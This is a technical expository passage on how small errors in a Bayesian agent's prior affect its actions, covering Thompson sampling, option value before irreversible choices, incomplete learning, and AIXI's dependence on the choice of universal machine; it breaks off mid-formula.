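Conversely, an agent can have small losses even if its actions are unstable. If a whole plan's total reward lies between 0 and H, the value bound of twice the prior distance implies that a Bayes-optimal planner with prior P′ loses at most 2Hε by P's estimate. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.2, compared with 20 for Thompson sampling. However, the Bayes-optimal planners with priors P and P′ may still choose differently in every round.

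For example, suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a new arm gives either 1 in every round or 0 in every round. Over 100 rounds, trying the new arm first gains 50 if it is good and loses 0.5 if it is bad, so a planner tries it if the probability that it is good exceeds 0.99%. The table compares priors of 1.04% and 0.94%, taking 1.04% as correct.

| Agent | Prior that the new arm is good | Chance of ever trying it | Expected total reward |
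| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | 1.04% | 100% | 50.025 |
| Planner | 0.94% | 0% | 50.000 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.04% | 65% | 49.878 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.94% | 61% | 49.883 |

The planner's behavior changes completely, and if the new arm is good, all 100 of its choices are different. Thompson sampling barely changes. Still, the planner's expected reward with the wrong prior is higher than Thompson sampling's with the right one. Thompson sampling even does slightly better with the wrong prior here, because it often tries the new arm too late for that to be worthwhile. The ordering of the worst-case bounds also doesn't predict which agent will be hurt more in a given problem.

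Simchowitz and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a simulation with 20 arms, ten rounds and 16 possible worlds. Four of the arms could identify the world but never gave high rewards, so Thompson sampling never played them. Another algorithm calculated one step ahead which arm's result would most improve the next choice. With the correct prior, it played an identifying arm first and earned much more than any version of Thompson sampling. This algorithm is also n-Monte Carlo, but their formula gives n = 4,600 here, so its sensitivity bound is informative only for priors within about one part in 92,000 of each other.

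### When the damage grows only in proportion to H

The example that requires H² has many arms, one of which carries information about the others. In simpler problems the guarantees are better. For any fixed policy, replacing P′ by P changes the expected regret by at most Hε. Thompson sampling with K arms has an expected regret of at most √(HK ln K / 2) when its prior is correct, so with the wrong prior it has at most

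√(HK ln K / 2) + Hε

With ten arms, 500 rounds and ε = 0.001, this is about 76, of which the error in the prior contributes only 0.5. The 2H²ε bound is 500, the largest possible loss. But with far more arms than rounds, the first term exceeds H and the advantage disappears.

Independent arms also limit the harm from a slightly wrong prior. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, count a mistake whenever an agent fails to play the best arm. They prove that if the prior is correct and treats the arms as independent, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average, as any other policy. (An early version of GPT-5.6 found the proof.) Changing the prior by ε changes any policy's expected number of mistakes by at most Hε. Thompson sampling with a slightly wrong prior that treats the arms as independent therefore makes, on average, at most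 twice the minimum number of mistakes plus 3Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra term is 0.3.

A confident but wrong prior leads to greater losses, whatever the algorithm. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) gives a lower bound on the loss for algorithms that favor the arms with the highest posterior probability of being best. In its example, a doctor chooses among eight doses of a chemotherapy drug, and the prior gives 80% to the wrong one. Identifying the right dose with 99% confidence then means losing at least as much as in 30 rounds at a dose that is worse by 0.2. The same formula gives 20 rounds for a uniform prior and 45 for a prior that puts 99.8% on the wrong dose. This minimum grows only with the logarithm of the odds, much more slowly than the worst-case loss for Thompson sampling.

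Some of this loss happens only once. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) examines arms whose average rewards depend linearly on unknown quantities with a bell-shaped prior. It splits the regret of Thompson sampling into a term that grows as √H and a "burn-in" term that stays fixed as H grows but is larger when the prior is more spread out. It also shows that, in general, no policy can avoid a burn-in loss. In simulations of repeated games, *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports that moving the center of a bell-shaped prior or changing its width tenfold made almost no difference to regret. A bell-shaped prior rules nothing out, so these simulations don't test the most dangerous kind of error, a prior that rules out the truth.

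### A loss that persists in every round

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) describes a bandit problem in which a wrong prior makes Thompson sampling lose a constant amount of reward per round. Safe arms give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. A risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and the two cases are equally likely. The wrong prior gives the 3/4 case a probability of only 1/H².

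Suppose the agent has one arm of each kind and plays 1,000 rounds. With the wrong prior, Thompson sampling plays the risky arm only if it draws the good case. The chance of that is one in a million in each round and about one in a thousand over the whole run. If the risky arm is good, the agent almost certainly loses a quarter per round until the end. Averaged over both cases, it loses about 125 in total. With the correct prior, it would play the risky arm half the time at first and soon learn which case holds.

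This is compatible with the standard guarantees that regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Cai and colleagues explain that those guarantees assume a fixed problem and prior, whereas here the weight of the good case shrinks as H grows. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) adds that the standard results assume diffuse priors, which ensure that the agent tries every arm often enough.

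Cai and colleagues call the error in this prior minimal because its relative entropy grows only as the logarithm of H, but in total variation the wrong prior is almost 0.5 away from the correct one. In their upper bound, the penalty for a wrong prior does not shrink as H grows, and they use the example to argue that the bound is tight in this respect. The example shows that the loss can persist, but for 1,000 rounds their bound is about 1.8 per round, which is more than the largest possible loss.

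A small error in the prior can have the same effect in a single world. Suppose the correct probability of the good case is 0.001, the wrong prior again gives it 1/H², and there are 10,000 rounds. The priors are less than 0.001 apart, and the average loss from never trying the risky arm is at most 0.00025 per round. But if the risky arm is good, the loss is still a quarter per round. An agent with the correct prior first tries the arm after about 1,000 rounds on average, while one with the wrong prior has about one chance in 10,000 of ever trying it. If the second agent could watch the risky arm's rewards without playing it, about 34 observations would typically bring it to even odds that the arm is good.

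## Irreversible choices and evidence that is never collected

The agent that ignored the risky arm could have tried it in any round, but its prior made every trial look wasteful, and without a trial its belief about the arm could not change. A prior can also have a permanent effect when a single action, such as pressing the button, ends the agent's chance to correct a mistake.

### When to press the button

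Suppose agents A and B can test the button's machinery before they decide. In the safe world every test comes out clean, so a single fault proves that the world is unsafe. Each test in the unsafe world has a 1% chance of revealing a fault, so a clean result is 0.99 times as likely there as in the safe world.

If the agents ignore the value of waiting, they press as soon as pressing has a positive expected value. A, at 0.9%, presses at once. B starts with odds of 0.011/0.989 on the unsafe world, and each clean result multiplies those odds by 0.99. After ten clean results, the odds fall below the boundary of 1/99 and B presses too.

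In the unsafe world, A loses 99 for certain. B does only slightly better, because there is a 90% chance that all ten tests come out clean. After 500 clean results, the agents' probabilities for the unsafe world would differ by little more than 0.001 percentage points, but both would have pressed before then.

Now let the agents take the value of waiting into account, and let waiting be free. An agent that gives the unsafe world probability p, and plans to press only after n clean results and no faults, expects

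(1 − p) − 99p × 0.99ⁿ

The value of testing before deciding grows with n, the number of tests available, because each test is another chance to find a fault. If the agents can run 500 tests before they must decide, A expects 0.985 from running them all and 0.1 from pressing immediately. B expects 0.982 from running them all and 0 from walking away. Both therefore wait, and they act identically whatever the tests show. In the unsafe world, the chance that they press falls to 0.7%.

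The agents may disagree again if waiting has a price or a deadline.

| Conditions | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of waiting ignored | Presses at once | Presses after 10 clean results |
| 500 free tests | Presses after 500 clean results | Presses after 500 clean results |
| 5 free tests | Presses after 5 clean results | Never presses |
| 0.001 per test, no deadline | Presses after 219 clean results | Presses after 239 clean results |
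| 0.009 per test, no deadline | Presses at once | Never presses |

With only five free tests, the option to press expires before B can collect the ten clean results it needs.

When tests have a cost, an agent that is about to press compares the cost of one more test with its expected benefit. The test prevents a loss of 99 if the world is unsafe and the fault shows up, so its expected benefit is 0.99 times the agent's current probability that the world is unsafe. If a test costs 0.001, testing is worthwhile until that probability drops to about 0.1%. B needs 20 more clean results than A to reach that point, and this is the only effect of their different priors on what they do. If a test costs 0.009, one more test is worth slightly less to A than it costs, so A presses. B walks away, because it would have to pay for too many tests before pressing.

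Weak tests have the same effect as expensive ones. If a test revealed a fault only one time in a thousand, a price of 0.001 would be enough to make A press at once and B walk away.

The option to test therefore replaces the single decision boundary with two. At a price of 0.001, agents with a prior below about 0.1% press at once, those above about 62% walk away, and those in between start testing. At 0.009, only agents between about 0.9% and 1% test at all, so two agents can have nearly the same prior and yet one presses at once while the other walks away.

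### Option value

Economists first studied the value of waiting in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area when development is irreversible and the benefits of preserving the area are uncertain. If the decision-maker may learn more about those benefits later, preservation has extra value, even for someone indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

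Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, similarly concluded that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often. The paper's example is a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If A ignores the value of waiting, it makes the same mistake. It treats the button as if it were certain to yield 0.1, and there would be no reason to delay a certain gain.

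*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) compares two definitions of option value that economists use. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already chosen to preserve. The other definition, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on investment, is the net value of preserving when learning is possible. For example, suppose A can run 100 tests, but the delay reduces its reward by a flat 0.2. Once A has decided to wait, the tests raise its expected reward by 0.56, which is the quasi-option value. Waiting is better than pressing at once by only 0.36, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value, because it includes the loss from the delay.

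A Bayes-optimal agent needs no separate bonus for option value, since it compares whole policies, including those that test first and act later. But it also uses its prior to estimate the value of waiting. An agent whose prior gives the unsafe world zero probability sees no benefit in running even one free test, although its prior is only 0.009 away from A's in total variation.

Uncertainty and irreversibility favor delay when a choice is all-or-nothing, but they may not when the agent chooses an amount and the benefits are not proportional to that amount. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, as when it requires equipment that has only one use. If every available action commits the agent to something, the agent can't keep its options open by doing nothing.

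*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) retells Marcus Hutter's "heaven and hell" example, an extreme case of this. An agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, but which action leads to which reward depends on which of two worlds the agent is in. Two agents that assign probabilities of 49.9% and 50.1% to the same world choose opposite actions, although each expects the other's choice to be worse by only 0.002 per step. In either world, one agent receives 1 at every later step and the other receives 0, and later evidence can't help the agent that receives 0.

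### Settling on the worse option

A prior can also have permanent effects in a problem without any irreversible actions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a known arm and a new arm, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The known arm gives 1 with probability 0.5. The new arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per round. Playing the known arm gives no information about the new one, so if it is optimal to play the known arm in one round, it is optimal in every later round.

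The new arm's results move the agent's odds that it is good up or down by a factor of 1.5. At the belief where the agent is just willing to play it, the agent plans to give up as soon as the odds fall one step below their starting point. Let φ be the expected discount factor at the moment that happens. If the arm is good,

φ = 0.99 × (0.4 + 0.6φ²)

because the next result is a 0 with probability 0.4, and otherwise the odds rise a step and must then fall two. The solution is 0.637. For a bad arm, 0.4 and 0.6 swap places, and the solution is 0.956. The new arm gains 0.1 per round if it is good and loses 0.1 per round if it is bad, so trying it pays if

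odds that it is good × (1 − 0.637) > 1 − 0.956

The odds must therefore exceed about 0.122, which corresponds to a probability of 10.9%.

An agent that starts at 50% gives up on the arm when its odds have fallen six steps. If the arm is good, the probability that the odds ever fall one step is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and the probability that they ever fall six steps is (2/3)⁶, or about 8.8%. If they do, the agent plays the worse arm forever, even though it is Bayes-optimal. The table shows how this probability depends on the discount factor and the prior.

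| Discount factor | Agent gives up below | Chance of missing a good arm, starting at 50% | Chance of missing a good arm, starting at 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 100% (never tries it) |
| 0.99 | 10.9% | 8.8% | 30% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |

A more patient agent misses a good arm less often. But Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, state the general result that when arms give no information about one another, an optimal agent that discounts future rewards at all has a positive probability of settling on an inferior arm.

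Such an agent has a sound reason to give up, because it expects to lose more than it would gain by trying again. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior of 50%, it gives up when its probability that the arm is good falls to about 8%, so according to its prior, about 8% of the arms it gives up on are good. If the arm is good, however, the agent loses 0.1 per round forever, and its total undiscounted loss grows without limit.

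Small differences in the prior can determine whether the agent learns anything. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that assigns a 10.8% probability to the new arm being good never plays it, while one that assigns 11% plays it at least once. If the arm is good, the second agent has a one-in-three chance of playing it forever and becoming certain that it is good, while the first agent's probability stays at 10.8%. The two priors are 0.002 apart in total variation, the same distance as between A's and B's.

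### How economists found incomplete learning

The idea comes from Rothschild (1974), *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, which considers a shopkeeper who doesn't know how demand depends on price and treats each possible price as an arm. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarize the result that a seller choosing from a finite list of prices may never learn what demand is like, even under an optimal policy. This outcome is usually called "incomplete learning", and its source is "endogenous data", meaning data that depend on the agent's own choices. Both terms appear in the title of Brezzi and Lai (2000), *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*.

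Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the analysis to much more general sets of actions. They showed that, under general conditions, the agent's beliefs always converge, but not necessarily to the truth. The optimal policy may lead to complete or incomplete learning, depending on the problem.

Harrison and colleagues give an example in which learning can stop without the seller ever giving up on a price. There are two possible demand curves. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal gives any information about which curve is true.

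A seller who always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer will charge 1 if they give the second curve a probability of exactly 2/3. At that price, average revenue is 0.5 under both curves, so the seller's belief never changes, however many customers come. A price of 0.78 would raise average revenue to 0.544 under the first curve, and a price of 1.33 would raise it to 0.533 under the second, but the seller never finds out which to charge.

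This can happen even when the prior is not exactly 2/3. Harrison and colleagues show that the short-sighted seller's prices can converge to the uninformative price. They also report Andrew McLennan's 1984 result that, for some pairs of demand curves, the same can happen to a seller who plans ahead optimally and discounts the future.

The remedy can cost the seller little. If the seller always keeps the price far enough from the crossing point, it learns the true curve exponentially fast. Harrison and colleagues modify the short-sighted rule in two ways to keep the seller's expected total loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

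Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, prove a related result for agents that accept a policy within ε of the best. There is always such a policy under which the agent learns everything the data could reveal, though under others it may learn far less. Our bandit agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, could follow its optimal plan for 1,000 rounds and from then on play the new arm in every other round, whatever it believed. It would become certain whether the arm is good. Because the extra trials lie so far in the future, the agent would expect at the start to lose less than 0.0005 out of a possible total of 100. Two policies with almost the same value can therefore lead to very different beliefs in the long run.

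Whether learning stops also depends on whether the agent can learn about one action by taking another. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) studies arms whose average rewards are all linear functions of one unknown number. If every arm's reward depends on that number, the agent learns it whichever arms it plays, so even an agent that always plays the arm that currently looks best settles on the best arm with probability 1.

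This guarantee no longer holds if one arm's reward doesn't depend on the unknown number. Mersereau and colleagues call such an arm a retirement option, because an agent that moves to it gets no further information and so never leaves. When the prior and the noise are bell-shaped and the retirement option is best for some values of the unknown number, an optimal agent has a positive chance of retiring by mistake.

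### Why merging does not prevent this

The merging theorems do not rule out a permanent disagreement between the agents at 10.8% and 11%, because the two follow different policies and therefore see different data. Both consider a good arm and a bad arm possible, so neither rules out anything that the other allows. Their predictions would merge if they followed the same policy and saw the same results.

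Leike explains the limit of what such an agent learns. When rewards depend on actions, a policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over histories. If the true environment has a positive prior weight, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to the history the agent's own policy produces, so the agent's estimate of that policy's value converges to the correct value. This convergence is on-policy, meaning it applies only to the policy the agent follows. Another policy may have a much higher value without the agent ever noticing.

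The agent that plays only the known arm is an extreme case. Its on-policy beliefs are perfect, so it never sees a surprising result that would reveal its mistake. Its counterfactual belief about what would happen if it played the other arm never changes from its prior.

Even if the two agents shared all their data, they could not learn whether the new arm is good unless someone played it. If both started just below 10.9%, neither would play it, so they would never find out, even though they would agree on every prediction along the history that occurs.

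When the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses, the prior can also determine which action the agent settles on, even after an unlimited amount of data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) defines a condition under which the data determine the agent's belief about the actions it keeps taking but may leave several beliefs possible about the rest. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) studies which actions such an agent can settle on. Roughly, an action can last if it is best under the hypotheses that best fit the data it produces. Several actions can meet this requirement, and the paper proves that for each one that meets a strict version of it, there are initial beliefs from which the agent is almost certain to settle on that action.

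### When the agent can revisit every state

In one class of environments, a Bayes-optimal agent does overcome its prior, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes. These environments have finitely many states, and the agent can observe which state it is in. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can reach every state from any other.

An agent with a constant discount factor doesn't do this, because it always looks the same distance ahead. Leike gives a discount rule with a growing horizon, in which the reward at step t has weight e^(−√t)/√t. If we leave out the last 1% of the value, an agent using this rule looks about 110 steps ahead at step 100, 940 at step 10,000 and 9,200 at step one million.

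Hutter proved that under these conditions the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best possible value in the true environment. The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy with one that discards its history at time t, explores the whole environment and then acts on the results. Because the agent can reach every state again, it can explore to any degree of confidence in a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps account for a shrinking share of the value that tends to zero, so the exploring policy's regret also goes to zero in every environment in the class.

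By the agent's own posterior, the Bayes-optimal policy has an average regret no larger than that of the exploring policy. If w_t is the posterior weight of the true environment at time t, then

regret in the true environment ≤ (average regret of the exploring policy) / w_t

The earlier bound on regret in a single world applies here too. Its numerator, the average regret, goes to zero. With probability 1, the weight of the truth, w_t, does not go to zero, because misleading data can't push it all the way down.

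The bandit example informally shows why the growing horizon matters. Consider an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that gave up on the new arm when it thought the arm had an 8% chance of being good. If its discount factor rose to 0.999, it would return to the arm, because it would then play the arm at any probability above 1.4%. As its horizon grew, it would keep returning until it knew whether the arm was good.

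If the horizon stays bounded, the guarantee fails even in environments where the agent can revisit every state, because a dogmatic prior can make the agent so pessimistic about exploring that it never explores.

A growing horizon is also not enough if the environment can change at an arbitrary time. Laurent Orseau proved this for agents that consider every computable environment, and called it the "good enough effect". Suppose one action gives a reward of ½ in every step, while another leads down a long path with no reward. If the agent kept returning to the path forever, its estimate of its own policy's value at the start of each trip would have to converge to the true value, which is close to zero. But the agent always keeps some weight on the true environment, where it could get ½ per step by taking the first action. Its estimate of the best available value therefore can't fall close to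 zero, so at some point it stops exploring. In another environment that looks the same until then, the path later leads to a reward of 1 in every step. The agent never discovers this, and from then on it gets ½ less per step than it could.

Leike proves that Thompson sampling avoids this problem. As long as the true environment has positive prior weight, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. This happens because the agent keeps drawing hypotheses that still have weight and follows each one long enough to test it.

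However, "the best possible value" here means the best the agent can still achieve from its current position. An agent that has chosen the action leading to zero reward forever counts as optimal, because nothing it does can change its reward any more. To limit the total loss, Leike must also assume recoverability, which means that an agent that acts as badly as possible until time t, and optimally from then on, must regain nearly all of the value as t grows. With some conditions on discounting, the average loss per step then goes to zero.

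Even that guarantee doesn't account for a loss that happens only once, such as the 99 from pressing the button in the unsafe world. An agent can guard against giving up on a good arm by repeatedly trying every action, but it will then eventually press the button. If harmless tests exist, the agent can use them to learn about the button without pressing it.

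## Why universal agents depend on the choice of machine

Statisticians usually choose a prior for one problem at a time. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every problem, which covers every pattern a computer program could produce and favors the simple ones. Marcus Hutter later used this prior to build AIXI, an agent meant to do well in any computable environment. The prior still depends on one arbitrary choice, the machine that runs the programs. A bad choice of machine adds only a limited amount of error to predictions, but it can determine everything the agent does.

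### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) gives Solomonoff's definition, which requires that for every other machine there is a fixed string of bits that works as an interpreter. Putting this string in front of any program makes the universal machine behave exactly as the other machine would on that program.

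Suppose we feed the machine random bits from tosses of a fair coin and watch what it prints. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the shortest programs p whose output begins with x

"Shortest" here means we don't count a program again when extra bits follow it. A particular 50-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−50). If that program prints ones forever, a run of a million ones has a prior probability of at least about 1 in 10^15, whereas a fair coin would produce that run with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

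The prior can also be written in a form closer to the mixtures used so far, where each computable way of generating data, ν, gets a weight of 2^(−K(ν)). Here K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program for ν. The two forms can give slightly different numbers, but they count as equivalent in the theory.

For an agent, the programs also read its actions, and they print percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. A universal mixture is then

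ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions), summed over all environments ν

where every weight is positive and the weights add up to at most 1. AIXI follows a policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. No computer can calculate this policy exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical ideal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe the precise sense in which it is optimal. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

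### What a change of machine does to predictions

Suppose that a machine U′ needs an interpreter of a bits to run programs written for U. Every program for U then becomes a program for U′ that is a bits longer, so for every string x

M_U′(x) ≥ 2^(−a) × M_U(x)

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives this constant. If U needs b bits to run programs for U′, the same inequality holds with the machines swapped and b in place of a. The two inequalities make up the invariance theorem: the probabilities that two machines assign to any string differ by at most a constant factor that doesn't depend on the string.

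*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if switching machines changes the length of each hypothesis's shortest program by at most c bits, then each hypothesis's weight changes by a factor of at most 4^c, once the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The change in program length accounts for a factor of up to 2^c, and the scaling can contribute another factor of up to 2^c.

The choice of machine has a limited effect on prediction. A hypothesis with positive weight on one universal machine has positive weight on every other, so if a computable process generates the data, predictors on any two such machines converge to its true probabilities. The bound on total prediction error is ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. It grows by at most about 0.69 for each extra bit needed to describe that hypothesis, or 69 for a hundred bits. According to *Realism about the external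 world* (2026), theorists therefore regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for all universal machines.

The constant can still be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes an ordinary machine and a string s of a million random bits, which the machine prints with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). He defines a bad machine that prints s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the bad machine runs the rest of it as the ordinary machine would. The bad machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above ½.

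*Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that invariance falls far short of guaranteeing that two machines make the same predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that, after a short sequence, a suitable choice of machine can make any continuation the most probable. It proposes putting prior knowledge before the data so that the sequence is never short.

However, Müller's bad machine does little harm to a predictor. The machine can run ordinary programs with a one-bit interpreter, so on any data the predictor's total error is at most 0.69 more than that of its ordinary counterpart. The predictor starts out expecting s, and the first bit that doesn't match s refutes that expectation.

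### Why the guarantee does not cover actions

A predictor receives the next observation whatever it believes, so it soon gets evidence against a false belief that causes large prediction errors. An agent's observations depend on its actions, so it may not get the evidence that would show a belief is false.

Part of the invariance theorem does carry over. Rewards are never negative, so a fixed policy's value also changes by at most a constant factor between machines. Let π_U be AIXI's policy on machine U and V_U the value under that machine's mixture. The argument that gave the 2d bound now gives

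V_U′(π_U) ≥ 2^(−a) V_U(π_U) ≥ 2^(−a) V_U(π_U′) ≥ 2^(−(a+b)) V_U′(π_U′)

AIXI on U therefore gets at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of the best possible value, when value is calculated using the prior of U′. This lower bound is a quarter with one-bit interpreters in both directions, and practically zero with 100-bit interpreters. A constant factor is harmless in the error budget, which uses its logarithm, but it can easily reverse the order of two policies.

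In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed universal machines on which AIXI behaves absurdly, showing that it can have no meaningful invariance theorem.

### A machine on which no action matters

The indifference prior is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter take an ordinary machine U and define a machine U′ that reads m extra bits at the start of each program. At each of the m steps, U′ flips the agent's action if the corresponding bit is 1 and keeps it if the bit is 0. It then runs the rest of the program on U with the resulting action.

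The prior treats the extra bits as coin tosses, so the action that reaches the environment is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent does. For every environment in which action 1 opens the left-hand door, there is an equally probable one in which it opens the right-hand door. All policies therefore have the same expected value, and the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Learning doesn't help within the m steps, because each step has a new bit.

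This machine is very contrived. It has no program of m bits or fewer, and it has to be built for a particular m. If the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds.

### A machine that enforces any policy

The dogmatic prior is more troubling because it also works for agents that never stop caring about the future. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, and any universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π prescribes. After the first deviation, ν pays a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

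ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every environment a positive weight, so it is a universal mixture as well. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent with this prior that has followed π so far has only one optimal action, the one π prescribes, as long as continuing with π has a value above ε under ξ.

The proof compares the two parts of the mixture:

1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to every percept. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their odds unchanged, and ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight, whatever the agent sees.
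2. Continuing with π has the same value under ν as under ξ, and by assumption this value is above ε.
3. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Since ξ has a share of ε/(1 + ε), deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation from π leads to hell. It keeps to π if it expects π to yield more than 0.01 out of a possible 1, since it can't expect more than 0.0099 from any deviation. It deviates only when it expects almost nothing from π.

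Leike later adapted the proof to cases where the mixture is not among the hypotheses. The adapted proof gives each environment a twin and moves a fraction 1 − ε of the environment's prior weight to it. The twin behaves exactly like the environment until the agent deviates from π, after which it always gives zero reward. While the agent follows π, an environment is as hard to tell from its twin as ν is from ξ.

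It follows that for every computable policy π, there is a machine on which AIXI earns within ε of what π would earn in every environment. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, an agent that is dogmatic about π earns an average of 1/3, although random guessing would earn 1/2. In a bandit problem, the agent can stay forever with any arm that gives some reward. Optimal bandit agents also sometimes settle on an inferior arm, but here the choice of machine determines which arm.

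The agent still learns to predict the results of its own policy, and it stays wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently.

### Consequences for intelligence and optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V_ν(π), summed over all environments ν

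The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is its value under the mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as the agent. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be almost anything. Leike and Hutter bring it arbitrarily close to the minimum by making AIXI dogmatic about a policy with a very low score.

The same happens if we keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. The measure can give a weight of 1 − ε to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. On a suitable machine, even a policy of doing nothing comes within ε of the top score.

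Pareto optimality doesn't use the weights, because it requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. Take any policy π, and suppose another policy does better in some environment. At some point in that environment, the two policies first choose different actions. A computable environment can replay the history up to this point, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, so it can't do at least as well as π everywhere.

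Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike replies that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior, and concludes that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence. The claim by Genewein and colleagues still holds because it refers to the prior explicitly, but it holds equally for an AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it do nothing.

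### A change that leaves the prior as it was

Leike's thesis adds the Gödel prior, which targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It keeps the programs proven never to overestimate the value of their own policy. At each step, it runs these programs for a limited time and follows the one with the highest value estimate.

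Before running a program, Leike's machine searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, spending k steps on the search at step k. If it found one, it would print a value of 2, even though values can't exceed 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. It therefore can't prove that the value of 2 will never appear, so no program passes AIXItl's test and AIXItl has no policy to follow.

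Each hypothesis has the same weight under both machines, so the distance between the two priors is zero by any measure. If an agent has to prove things about its prior, its actions can depend on how the prior is written as well as on the probabilities the prior assigns.

### How large a change the dogma needs

The length of the interpreters is the natural measure of how large a change of machine is. Leike gives these upper bounds, where K(U) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the ordinary machine on itself.

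| Prior | Bits the ordinary machine needs to run the bad one | Bits the bad machine needs to run the ordinary one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + constant | 0 |

By this measure, the dogmatic machine can be close to an ordinary one. For ε = 0.01, it runs ordinary programs after reading only 7 extra bits, and K(π) is also small if π is a simple policy, such as always taking the same action.

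In total variation, however, the change is large. The formula gives ν a weight of ½ and the original mixture only ε/2, so ν has 99% of the total weight when ε = 0.01. Unsurprisingly, an agent behaves differently when it is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. The theorem therefore doesn't show that AIXI's actions are sensitive to changes in its prior that are small in total variation.

The same construction with a small weight gives an answer to that question. Let the new prior be

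ξ_δ = (1 − δ) ξ + δ ν

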